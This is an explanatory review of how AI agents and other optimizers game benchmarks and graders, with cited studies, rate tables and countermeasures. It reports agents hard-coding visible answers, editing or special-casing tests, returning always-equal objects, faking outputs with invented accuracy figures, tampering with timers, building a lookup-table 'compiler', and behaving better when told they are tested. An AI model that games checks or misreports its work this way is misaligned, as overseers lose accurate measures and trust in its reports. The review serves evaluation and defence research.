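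The results changed when Bertran and colleagues let the agents open the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. The agents had trained on the validation examples. Some of these tasks also had smaller tests or deliberately wrong labels, but every exploit required access to the examples. The researchers didn't give the same aggressive instructions to agents that could see only scores, so the experiment doesn't show what such agents would do.

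One such agent may have appeared in an experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. Each method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. According to The Decoder's account, one agent extracted test labels by systematically trying different answers and watching how the evaluation server responded, much as one can recover an answer key from a leaderboard.

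Agents can also make real progress this way. In a follow-up, Anthropic had agents repeatedly revise training methods to raise scores on safety benchmarks. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit of the model's behaviour in multi-turn conversations.

### When a noisy score looks like overfitting

MLE-bench, which tests agents on past Kaggle contests, initially seemed to show a larger problem. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied agents that generate many solutions and choose one to submit. Choosing by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026).

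That figure overestimates the harm from overfitting. Choosing the solution with the best test score also selects for luck on the test, so choosing by validation score would look worse even if that score were unbiased. Earlier agents also calculated their own validation scores, often on different random splits of the data, so a bug or a favourable split could rank a poor solution first.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed the splits, hid the labels, scored solutions outside the agent's environment, and kept separate data for the final choice. Their agent's average percentile rank rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72 hours, whereas earlier agents had levelled off or got worse with more time. The new agent also had more processors and better tools, but the researchers removed components one at a time and concluded that noise rather than memorised data had caused the earlier decline.

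Small validation sets are still a risk. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) discusses a study in which automated tuning often chose models that did worse on test data, especially when the dataset had about 1,000 examples or fewer. Running the tuner longer didn't make the problem worse.

More attempts also inflate the score only slightly if the agent does nothing but pick the highest-scoring model. If every model has a true accuracy of 90% and their errors on a 5,000-item test are unrelated, the best of 100 will look 1.1 points better than it is, on average, and the best of 10,000 only half a point more.

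### Companies that submit many versions

A difference of half a point can still decide who comes first. In 2015, the organisers of the ImageNet challenge announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, when the rules allowed two a week. The team had reported an error rate of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82%, on a test of 100,000 images with secret labels. The organisers asked the team not to take part for a year.

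If all 200 submissions had been equally good, with unrelated errors, chance would have made the best one look about 0.19 points better than it was, which is most of Baidu's lead. But even the permitted 48 or so submissions would have inflated the best score by about 0.15 points. The excess submissions mattered more if the team used the scores to tune its system, as the Higgs team did.

Chatbot Arena rates chatbots using visitors' votes rather than a fixed answer key. Each visitor compares answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The highest-rated of 27 equally good versions would have a rating about two standard errors too high.

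The site's operators replied that they publish ratings only for models that companies release to the public, and that the paper's simulation wrongly treated the versions as equally good. Publishing only those ratings removes the effect of a lucky score in testing if the released model is rated on new votes. But a company that tested 27 versions still has an advantage over a competitor that may have tested only one, because it has had more chances to learn what voters like.

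Access to the site's data was also unequal. The paper estimates that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. It also estimates that training on even a limited amount can improve results on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same source, by up to 112% in relative terms. A language model grades ArenaHard, so the gain among human voters could be smaller. Checking whether such a gain extends to other uses requires a different test, because new votes on the same site come from the same kinds of users and questions.

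### A rule for telling reuse from probing

To tell ordinary reuse from deliberate probing, an evaluator can ask whether the optimizer would have been content to make each submission its final entry. The answer is usually yes for a newly trained model, because it is an attempt at the task. The answer is no for an answer sheet that changes a single answer from the last one, or for a random mixture of two earlier entries, because these are submitted mainly to learn their scores. Repeated small adjustments that track the public score, like the Higgs team's, fall in between.

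If nearly all the submissions pass, a reasonable estimate of the inflation is the luck of the best among k equally good models:

inflation ≤ √(2 ln k) × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. For 1,000 submissions at 80% accuracy on 10,000 items, this gives 1.5 points. Adaptive submissions can exceed the estimate, so it isn't a guarantee, but it is similar in size to the gaps on Kaggle and in the agent experiments.

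If many submissions fail, the evaluator should assume the worst case for the number of scores returned. On a yes-or-no test of 1,000 items, that could mean the optimizer has recovered the whole answer key. The same assumption makes sense when nobody has kept the submissions, or when an agent was under strong pressure to raise the score, unless the result is similar on a second set of items whose scores were never returned. Neither estimate applies if the optimizer can open the test items.

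## Judging what visible tests and grading code make possible

An optimizer that can read the evaluator can learn how to pass it directly instead of inferring this from scores. If it reads the tests, it can write the expected answers into its solution or tune the solution to the test inputs. If it reads the grading code or a judge model's prompt, it can find what the evaluator never checks. It can then submit a wrong answer that passes even though the evaluator works exactly as written.

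Suppose the grader in the prime-counting task only checks whether the correct number appears somewhere in the printed output, and doesn't check the returned value. For n = 1,000 the correct number is 168, so a program that prints every whole number from 0 to 1,000 passes. An agent that has read this grading code can use the same trick for any n without knowing the answer, because there are never more than n primes up to n.

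| Submission | Visible tests | Fresh tests, same evaluator | Visible tests, clean evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | passes | fails nearly all | passes |
| Program that prints every number | passes | passes | passes |
| Empty function, edited grader | passes | passes | fails |

Fresh tests and an untampered copy of the grader won't expose the program that prints every number, because it exploits a gap in the original grader. To catch it, the evaluator needs a stricter check or a person who looks at the output. With this kind of grader, reading the grading code is as effective as editing it and harder to detect.

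### How often agents copy answers they can see

In *EvilGenie*, agents can open the file of expected answers. Gabor and colleagues divide the problems into 145 clear ones and nine ambiguous ones. On an ambiguous problem, the grader accepts only one of several valid answers, or a test contradicts the problem statement. For some of these problems, the accepted answer is arbitrary, so an honest solution has almost no chance of passing.

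They ran three commercial coding agents, all using models from 2025:

| Problems and behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear: honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Clear: hard-coded answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Clear: modified test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Clear: heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Ambiguous: hard-coded answers | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
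| Ambiguous: heuristic solution | 11.1% | 22.2% | 0% |

The three agents made hard-coded submissions in 4 of 435 attempts on clear problems and in 9 of 27 attempts on ambiguous ones. There were only nine ambiguous problems, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. Even with open access to the answers, the agents rarely copied them when they had a fair chance of solving the problem.

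Hard-coding also didn't always work. At least two of Claude Code's three attempts on clear problems failed even the visible tests, because it had hard-coded only some of the answers. Hard-coding worked better on ambiguous problems, where eight of the nine hard-coded submissions passed every visible test. Five of those eight failed at least one test that the researchers had held back. The other three may have passed the held-back tests because they combined copied answers with a general method, as agents often do.

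Of Claude Code's 30 heuristic solutions to clear problems, 24 failed the visible tests, three passed only the visible tests, and three also passed the held-out tests. The last three passed because the tests for the problem covered the possible inputs poorly. Fresh tests from the same source can miss the same inputs as the visible ones, so they won't necessarily expose a solution that works only on common inputs.

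Gabor and colleagues suggest that agents are less willing to hard-code a wrong answer than a valid one they would not have given themselves. On ImpossibleBench, where only wrong answers pass the altered tests, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%.

The researchers also ran a range of models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with the same basic agent software. They found no clear trend in cheating over time, although the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. But better models find the same problems easier, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

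*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides some evidence for that. It tested 13 models on multi-step jobs such as searching service logs and training a predictive model. Each step had a standard version and a hard version with more data, tighter limits and more checks, but the same shortcuts. Honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one.

| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard | Runs with an exploit, hard |
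|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

None of the 13 models cheated less on the hard version. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant by themselves, so the evidence is the pattern across all the models. An evaluator who finds no cheating on easy tasks shouldn't assume the same agent will be honest on hard ones.

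### Passing every visible test without a working program

Contest problems have short tests, and agents usually either solve the problem or don't. With larger programs, agents have more scope to pass the tests without doing the job. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 such programs to build from a written specification, from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see an average of 59 tests per task, each checking one feature. The researchers held back another 93 on average, which combined features that the specification already required, and measured the difference between the pass rates on the two sets.

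Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. The largest difference between visible and held-out scores was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the difference rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and looked up the output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Codex could generate the answers from the test inputs, so hiding the expected outputs from an agent gives little protection if the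 sandbox contains a tool that can produce them.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software that chose between attempts kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher. Anyone who chooses among submissions by visible score could also throw away the better program.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. In a more typical failure, an agent building a database wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. Each piece worked by itself, and the program passed every visible test. But the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join, so queries that combined these features failed, and the program passed only 35% of the held-out tests.

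Zhao and colleagues call any positive difference reward hacking, but they accept that the database agent wasn't cheating deliberately. Some of the difference is ordinary lack of skill, because their held-out tests are harder than the visible ones and different in kind. Lack of skill would also explain why weaker models had larger differences. The benchmark is better evidence of how far a visible score can overstate a program's quality than of how often agents game tests.

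More thorough visible tests did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the difference fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues think combining features was too difficult on those tasks. That explanation seems incomplete, because an agent that couldn't combine features should have failed the new visible tests too, which would have narrowed the difference. Unless the new tests were a small part of the visible set, the agents had probably fitted their programs to the specific combinations they could see.

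### What an agent learns from the grading code

On one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to clean data, train a predictive model and report its accuracy. The workspace included a script that checked submissions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script and worked out that it never loaded the predictive model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures, which passed every check. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero described this as prioritizing a valid submission under time pressure.

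The script worked as intended. It checked that three figures were present and that a model file existed, which would be enough to catch an honest agent's formatting mistakes. A second grader outside the sandbox recomputed the results on hidden data and exposed the fake. Thaman's rates therefore measure how often agents tried an exploit, rather than how many points it would have earned them.

Across all models and tasks, the most common exploit, at 31% of cases, was skipping required work and faking its output, as in this example. Finding answers or other decisive information in nearby files made up 24%. In one such run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which would have taken about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a file where the grader stored the answers and copied them in two calls. Special-casing visible tests was a leading exploit for only one model, Gemini 2.5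 Pro. These results suggest that in longer jobs agents gain more from knowing what goes unchecked than from knowing the tests, though these tasks may have offered fewer test items to copy than a coding benchmark does.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains, in which each step used the output of the one before. Exploits became much more common once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the agent couldn't see, and Thaman attributes the increase to agents becoming more inclined to take shortcuts once they couldn't verify their own work. If so, hiding the data stops an exploit from succeeding but may also lead to more attempts. Longer chains are also harder in other ways, so the cause is unclear from this evidence.

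Thaman closed the gaps by restricting file access, protecting the files used in grading, making the checks stricter and varying the intermediate outputs. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Restricting file access alone cut exploits by 36.9%, and hardening the checks and protecting the grading files cut them by 41.5%. When o3 couldn't reach the folder with the stored identifiers, it solved the log task honestly. It was able to do the work, and had read the answers because that was quicker.

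### Wrong answers that satisfy a judge model

When a language model does the grading, its instructions can have gaps too. Unlike ordinary grading code, the model also reads the submission as text, so a submission can be written to confuse it.

The best-known demonstration is *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024). The researchers submitted the same text for every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. The text answered none of the questions, but it imitated the layout of the judge's instructions so that the judge misread what it was comparing. It achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%. The researchers assumed that they couldn't see the test questions, so the gain came from knowing how the judge worked.

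That judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, and the result doesn't show how a current judge would respond to the same text. More recently, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) described tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with planted shortcuts. The benchmark's grader correctly marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice first suspected the grader was faulty. The model had said that its solution used certain numbers, but the code contained slightly different ones that changed what the solution did. A judge that read only the model's account would have been misled.

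### Finding the same gap from scores alone

An optimizer can find a gap in the grading code without reading it. Gabor and colleagues describe an early example involving GenProg, a system that evolves computer programs by changing them and keeping the variants that do well on tests. On a sorting task, it produced a program that returned an empty list. The check only tested whether the output was in order, and an empty list always is. GenProg could not read or understand the check, and found the gap using only the score.

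An optimizer can easily find by chance that a checker accepts an empty list, but many gaps are harder to find because a fake has to meet several conditions at once. Suppose a checker has five conditions, each met by only one of ten options. If the evaluator reports only pass or fail for the whole submission, the optimizer may need 100,000 attempts. If it reports each condition separately, ten attempts are enough, because the optimizer can test a new option for all five conditions each time. After nine attempts it knows the right option for each condition, and it can combine them in the tenth. An agent that can read the checker can choose all five correctly on its first attempt.

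A coding agent with a few submissions therefore gains a lot from reading the checker. A training run gains much less because it may make millions of scored attempts, and any that exploit a gap in the checker earn the same reward as honest solutions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports recent evidence that successful cheating during training reinforces the behaviour.

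Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models fits this account. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model, but V3 was then trained mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, and R1-Zero's rate was far higher in all four groups of tasks. Among OpenAI's models, the rate ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which was trained more heavily with reinforcement learning.

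This evidence is weaker than it may look because the two DeepSeek models differ in their whole later training, not only in whether it used reinforcement learning. The tests also gave both models access to the files, so the comparison can't show that R1-Zero had learned any particular trick from scores alone. It may have learned a general habit of looking for the shortest way to pass. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce that habit, either. Thaman says reinforcement learning was part of the training of the two Claude 4.5 models, which used no exploits on the standard tasks.

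Selecting among finished programs has a similar effect. The software that chose the fake compiler in *SpecBench* used only the visible score. More rounds of search didn't reliably reduce the difference between the visible and held-out scores, and often made the worst cases worse. Hiding the grading code makes a gap in the grading harder to find, but an optimizer with enough scored attempts may still find it.

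### Where tuning to the tests becomes gaming

Programmers are supposed to run tests, see what fails and change the code, so a program that does better on its visible tests than on other inputs isn't necessarily the result of cheating.

In one *EvilGenie* problem, the grader required an exact number of decimal places, which varied from test to test for no stated reason. Claude's solution calculated each answer correctly, then compared it with the answers in the test file to decide how to print it. Gabor and colleagues don't count this as reward hacking, because the agent had solved the problem and used the file only to match an arbitrary format. On fresh tests, the program might fail, as a lookup table would, but because it printed a correct number in the wrong format. That generalization gap would reflect a fault in the grader rather than a lack of ability.

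Speed tests are harder to classify. For comparison with the planted shortcuts, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary task from TerminalBench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. The model had to speed up a graph-matching routine. The task had known flaws, and peralice raised the target to make it hard to reach. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the function the grader measured, and made many optimisations that suited the evaluation set.

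Moving work outside the measured function is gaming, because the user still has to wait for that work. Optimisations that suit the evaluation's graphs are harder to judge. They are good engineering if users have similar graphs, but if the speed comes from a peculiarity of the test graphs, it will disappear in use. An evaluator can tell which is the case by timing the routine on a new sample of users' graphs. The timer has to cover the whole job, because a new sample wouldn't expose work done outside it.

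The agent's motive isn't the only consideration. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, points out that loopholes also make comparisons between models unfair, because they penalise a model that follows the intent of the instructions more closely (NIST, 2025). If one model tailors its code to the evaluation set and another writes a general solution, the first may rank higher without being more useful.

### How often current models take shortcuts

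The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch, gives further rates.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
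|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | InternetUA |

These rates cover more than gaming by reading alone. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the definition also includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. A user can learn something about the agent's conduct from that example, but nothing about what it would do with a visible test file.

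Whether cheating is becoming more common depends on what one measures. In tests on public bug-fixing benchmarks, Cursor found it far more common among newer models, though GPT models didn't show the same rise. The models usually cheated by looking up a known fix. Rogero's review also concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests. But the lowest rates in Gray Swan's table are for models released in November 2026, and Anthropic's reasoning models improved over time on *EvilGenie*.

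Rankings also change from one test to another. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's results. On the unfinished benchmark of planted shortcuts that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and two environments accounted for most of its cheating.

Some of Fable 5.2's restraint may depend on signs that it is being tested. In one environment where it did cheat, peralice added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The tests took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

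One reason not to rely on planted shortcuts alone is that they can look like traps, while a weak timer or a narrow set of test inputs looks like part of the job. Fable 5.2 exploited the grader's flaws on the graph-matching task, which contained no planted shortcut. Overall, peralice judged that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, although it takes planted shortcuts only a third as often.

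## Comparing read access with edit access

On the ten visible prime-counting tests, the lookup table scored as high as the empty function did with the edited grader. The same tie is possible on any fixed test set that an optimizer can read in full, however hard the problems are, as long as some program could pass every test. A lookup table then earns the highest score the evaluator can give, so editing the evaluator can't raise the score.

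The argument has three exceptions. If the optimizer can't see some of the tests, its table has no answers for them. If two tests require different answers to the same question, no table can pass both. And if the score is a quantity such as running time, an optimizer that controls the clock can report a better time than any real program could achieve.

The loss from unseen tests is easy to calculate. Let r be the share of tests that the optimizer can read, and h the share of the others that it can solve honestly. Copying then gives a score of

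r + (1 − r)h,

while an edited evaluator can give 1. Editing therefore adds (1 − r)(1 − h). If 70% of the tests are visible and the optimizer can solve 40% of the rest, copying gives 82% and editing adds 18 points. The difference is larger on the many coding benchmarks that give credit for a task only if the program passes every test. There, a single unseen test can cost the lookup table all its credit for the task.

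Edit access can also be less useful than read access. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness undid the edits to tests that CAISI found, but a copied fix would still have passed.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

An experiment can show which route agents take when both are open. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass them. The tasks were 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, where the agent writes a single function, and 349 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

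Each task has two altered versions. In the *one-off* version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the right answer is 4. In the *conflicting* version, the original test stays and a second test requires a different answer to the same question. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the bug fixes, the researchers checked that both the official solution and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

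The main instructions told agents not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a faulty one, so any pass is a cheat. Agents could make up to ten submissions, and on the bug-fixing tasks they could read and change the test files.

The lookup-table argument applies to the one-off version, because a program can pass by returning the wrong value for one input. The conflicting version falls under the argument's exception for contradictory tests. Two later studies reused the single-function tasks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, and *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight models Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3.

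| Model and tasks | Cheated, one-off | Cheated, conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, bug fixes (Zhong and colleagues) | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, single functions (Ghosh) | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, single functions (Bobadilla and colleagues) | 21% | 4% |

The rows aren't comparable because the instructions and tools differed. But agents cheated less often when the tests contradicted each other, even though in all three studies they could have edited the test file, and an edit works equally well on either version. If they had treated editing as just another way to pass, the two columns would be similar.

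One possible reason is that agents are less willing to edit a test than to fit their code to it. Another is that a contradiction is easier to recognise as a fault. The Qwen model ended 72 of its 197 runs without changing any file, and 51 of those 72 were on conflicting tasks. This suggests that it often detected the problem and stopped.

GPT-5's cheating rate of 76% is much higher than the rate of about 0% that Gabor and colleagues cite for the same benchmark. The type of task probably explains the difference, since GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off single-function tasks.

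### Passing contradictory tests without editing them

Zhong and colleagues found four ways of cheating:

- changing the tests
- special-casing the test inputs
- returning an always-equal object
- keeping a record of earlier calls, so that the function can answer the same question differently the second time

Special-casing the tests requires only read access, while returning an object that compares equal to everything works like an edit to the evaluator. A program that records earlier calls can use that record as a lookup table based on the order of the tests as well as their inputs. It can then pass two contradictory tests without changing the evaluator, as long as the harness runs them in a known order and doesn't restart the program in between. Contradictory tests are therefore only a partial exception to the argument.

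In one set-up, the model had no tools, so it could only read the tests in its instructions and reply with code for the function. GPT-5 passed as many as 92% of the conflicting single-function tasks under looser instructions, which still told it not to modify the tests, and 1% under the strictest instructions. An agent can therefore pass tests that contradict each other without permission to change any file.

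The breakdown by method covers only the bug-fixing tasks, so it isn't clear how many of GPT-5's passes relied on a record of calls and how many on tampering from inside the submission. A harness can stop a program from keeping a record of calls by running each test in a new process, as long as the program can't store anything between runs.

On the bug-fixing tasks, the choice of method depended heavily on the model. With conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their cheats, while the Claude models of the time and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of theirs. On one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder still mostly changed the tests, although special-casing would have been enough, so they seem to have done it out of habit.

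### Taking away edit access and then read access

Zhong and colleagues also ran the bug-fixing tasks with three levels of access to the tests. Agents had full access, had read-only access, or couldn't see the tests. In the read-only condition, the harness undid any edits to the tests before scoring.

Read-only access stopped agents from passing by changing the tests, but it didn't stop them from special-casing the tests or returning objects that compare equal to everything. So it worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from code general enough to accept the unexpected value as well as the right one.

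However, agents did worse on the unaltered tasks when they couldn't see the tests, and read-only access restored their honest performance. Hiding the tests to prevent gaming may therefore also make honest work harder.

These results measure how often agents cheat when they can't succeed honestly. They don't show how much each kind of access would raise scores on an ordinary benchmark, where agents can solve many of the tasks and have less reason to cheat.

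### Newer Claude models fitted their code to the tests

Ghosh ran the single-function tasks in an environment where an agent could have gamed the evaluation by editing the tests. The harness graded each submission using the test file as the agent had left it, and recorded every action in a log the agent couldn't change.

| Model | Cheated, one-off | Cheated, conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
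| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Another nine cheats occurred in runs where the instructions mentioned monitoring, bringing the total to 55. In all 55, the agent fitted its code to the faulty test, either by adding an explicit exception for one input or by changing a general rule so that it gave the wrong value. No agent passed by leaving an edited test in place, even on the conflicting tasks, where special-casing couldn't work.

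Sonnet sometimes edited a test temporarily. In three runs across the studies, it disabled the faulty check, ran the remaining tests and then restored the file. It might have done this to see whether the rest of the code worked. One of the three runs ended in a special-cased pass. The final files contained no sign of the edit, which Ghosh found only in the log.

The agents also didn't need many scores to find a way to cheat. For these tasks, reading the test file was usually enough. In 16 of the 55 cheats, the agent wrote the special case into the first version of its code, before running any tests. The median cheat came on the agent's fourth turn, and a longer run of failures didn't make cheating more likely.

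Adding a single sentence to the instructions removed most of Sonnet's cheating. Ghosh tried four sentences on the same 60 one-off tasks:

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| This session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 of 60 |

Sonnet's results on the original tasks hardly changed, at 28 or 29 out of 30 in every condition. The plain rule had the largest effect although it doesn't refer to an observer, so fear of detection can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Ghosh told Sonnet that its session was recorded but gave it a supposedly private command line. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 without the private command line, and didn't use that command line to write any of the cheats. In a further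 40 runs, Sonnet could have rewritten its own transcript but never did.

Agents still differ in whether they cheat by reading the tests or by editing them. Bobadilla and colleagues used the same tasks and found opposite habits in their two models. Qwen changed the tests in 13 of its 18 cheats, while Mistral fitted its code to them in 28 of 31. In four of the runs that count as cheating, the test file was broken, and changing it may have been a legitimate repair. The difference between the models is still large, and an evaluator can't predict from the task alone which method an agent will use.

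### When the score is a running time

Reading the tests can make a program faster as well as more accurate, because looking up a stored answer takes almost no work. If computing an answer takes ten seconds and looking it up takes a thousandth of a second, the lookup is 10,000 times faster. With edit access, a model could alter the clock to report a time of zero.

That last difference matters only under some scoring rules. If the evaluator gives full marks to any routine at least ten times faster than the original, the lookup and the altered clock get the same score. If it ranks submissions by time with no upper limit, the optimizer with the altered clock ranks higher.

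OpenAI's o3 used both read and edit access in the graphics-processor case described earlier. It read the answer instead of computing it, and tampered with the timer to hide whatever time the run still took.

A program can sometimes save time by reusing warm-up outputs, a method Shao and colleagues mention. It doesn't need to read any answers in advance. A harness may run a routine once before starting the timer so that start-up delays don't affect the measurement. If the timed run uses the same input, the routine can return its saved result. Changing the input for the timed run would prevent this, and the evaluator wouldn't have to hide anything.

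Other quantities have a natural best value that an optimizer can look up. Shao and colleagues describe a task that asked for an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The best known design for the task uses 60 comparisons and is publicly documented. An agent submitted that design with no sign of having searched for one, and received full marks. By editing the grader, the agent could have recorded a number below 60, but a result better than the best known one would probably make someone check it.

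### Locking the grading code and the test data separately

Coding tests usually check what a finished program returns. In machine-learning tasks, the agent can also read the held-out data while it trains a model. Atinafu and Cohen compared reading that data to tampering on three tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying the CIFAR-10 photographs and judging whether sentences were positive or negative. In each task, the agent could propose changes to the training and evaluation code.

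They used four permission regimes. In the first, nothing was locked. In the second, the score came from an untouched copy of the evaluator. In the third, the training code couldn't open the test data, and the fourth combined both protections. For each regime and each of two language models, they ran 120 episodes with a scripted attacker. They also ran 240 episodes with two unscripted agents, whose instructions asked for a better score but didn't mention cheating.

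| Regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted reading of test data | Unscripted tampering | Unscripted reading of test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing locked | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table shows the share of episodes in which each attack succeeded. The scripted results are a good check of the locks, but they don't estimate how often agents cheat, since a script makes the same attempt every time. They also can't show which attack raises the score more, because Atinafu and Cohen counted reading as successful if nothing blocked it, whether or not the score rose.

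The unscripted results are weak evidence that agents prefer editing to reading. The two language models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-7B (7 billion), are far less capable than the models people now use as agents. They may have been unable to use the test data even if they detected it.

The reported rate of exactly 50% for both language models is also suspicious. The paper combines the two unscripted agents and gives no separate rates. If one agent changed the evaluation script in every episode and the other never did, the combined rate would be 50%, but it would reflect the choice of agents rather than a general tendency to tamper half the time.

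The definition of an attempt is broad, since it includes any proposed change to the evaluation script, whatever the reason. At least some of the changes inflated the reported scores, which were well above the trusted ones when the evaluator was unlocked. The zero for reading could be an undercount, because the logging may miss files opened by a separate process.

Using both locks added about 2% to the median running time when the agent made no changes. With the unscripted agents, the regimes that locked the evaluator added 25% to 31%. The detectors raised no false alarms in control runs where the agent changed nothing.

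### Ten benchmarks that an auditor could pass without solving anything

Well-known benchmarks have both kinds of weakness. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI auditor called BenchJack. It studies a benchmark's code, lists the flaws and writes an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving the tasks. They applied it to ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. A second AI agent then patched each benchmark, and BenchJack looked for a new exploit.

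In the table, "readable answers" means the exploit mainly uses answers the agent can obtain. "Shared environment" means the grader runs where the agent has been working, or relies on results the agent can alter. In the last two benchmarks, the grader runs text from the agent as code, which also gives the agent a way to edit the evaluator.

| Benchmark | Main flaw | Passed before patching | Passed after one round |
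|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | readable answers | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 |
| WebArena | readable answers | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 |
| OSWorld | shared environment | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 |
| SWE-bench Pro | shared environment | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 |
| SWE-bench Verified | shared environment | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench | shared environment | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 |
| SkillsBench | shared environment | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 |
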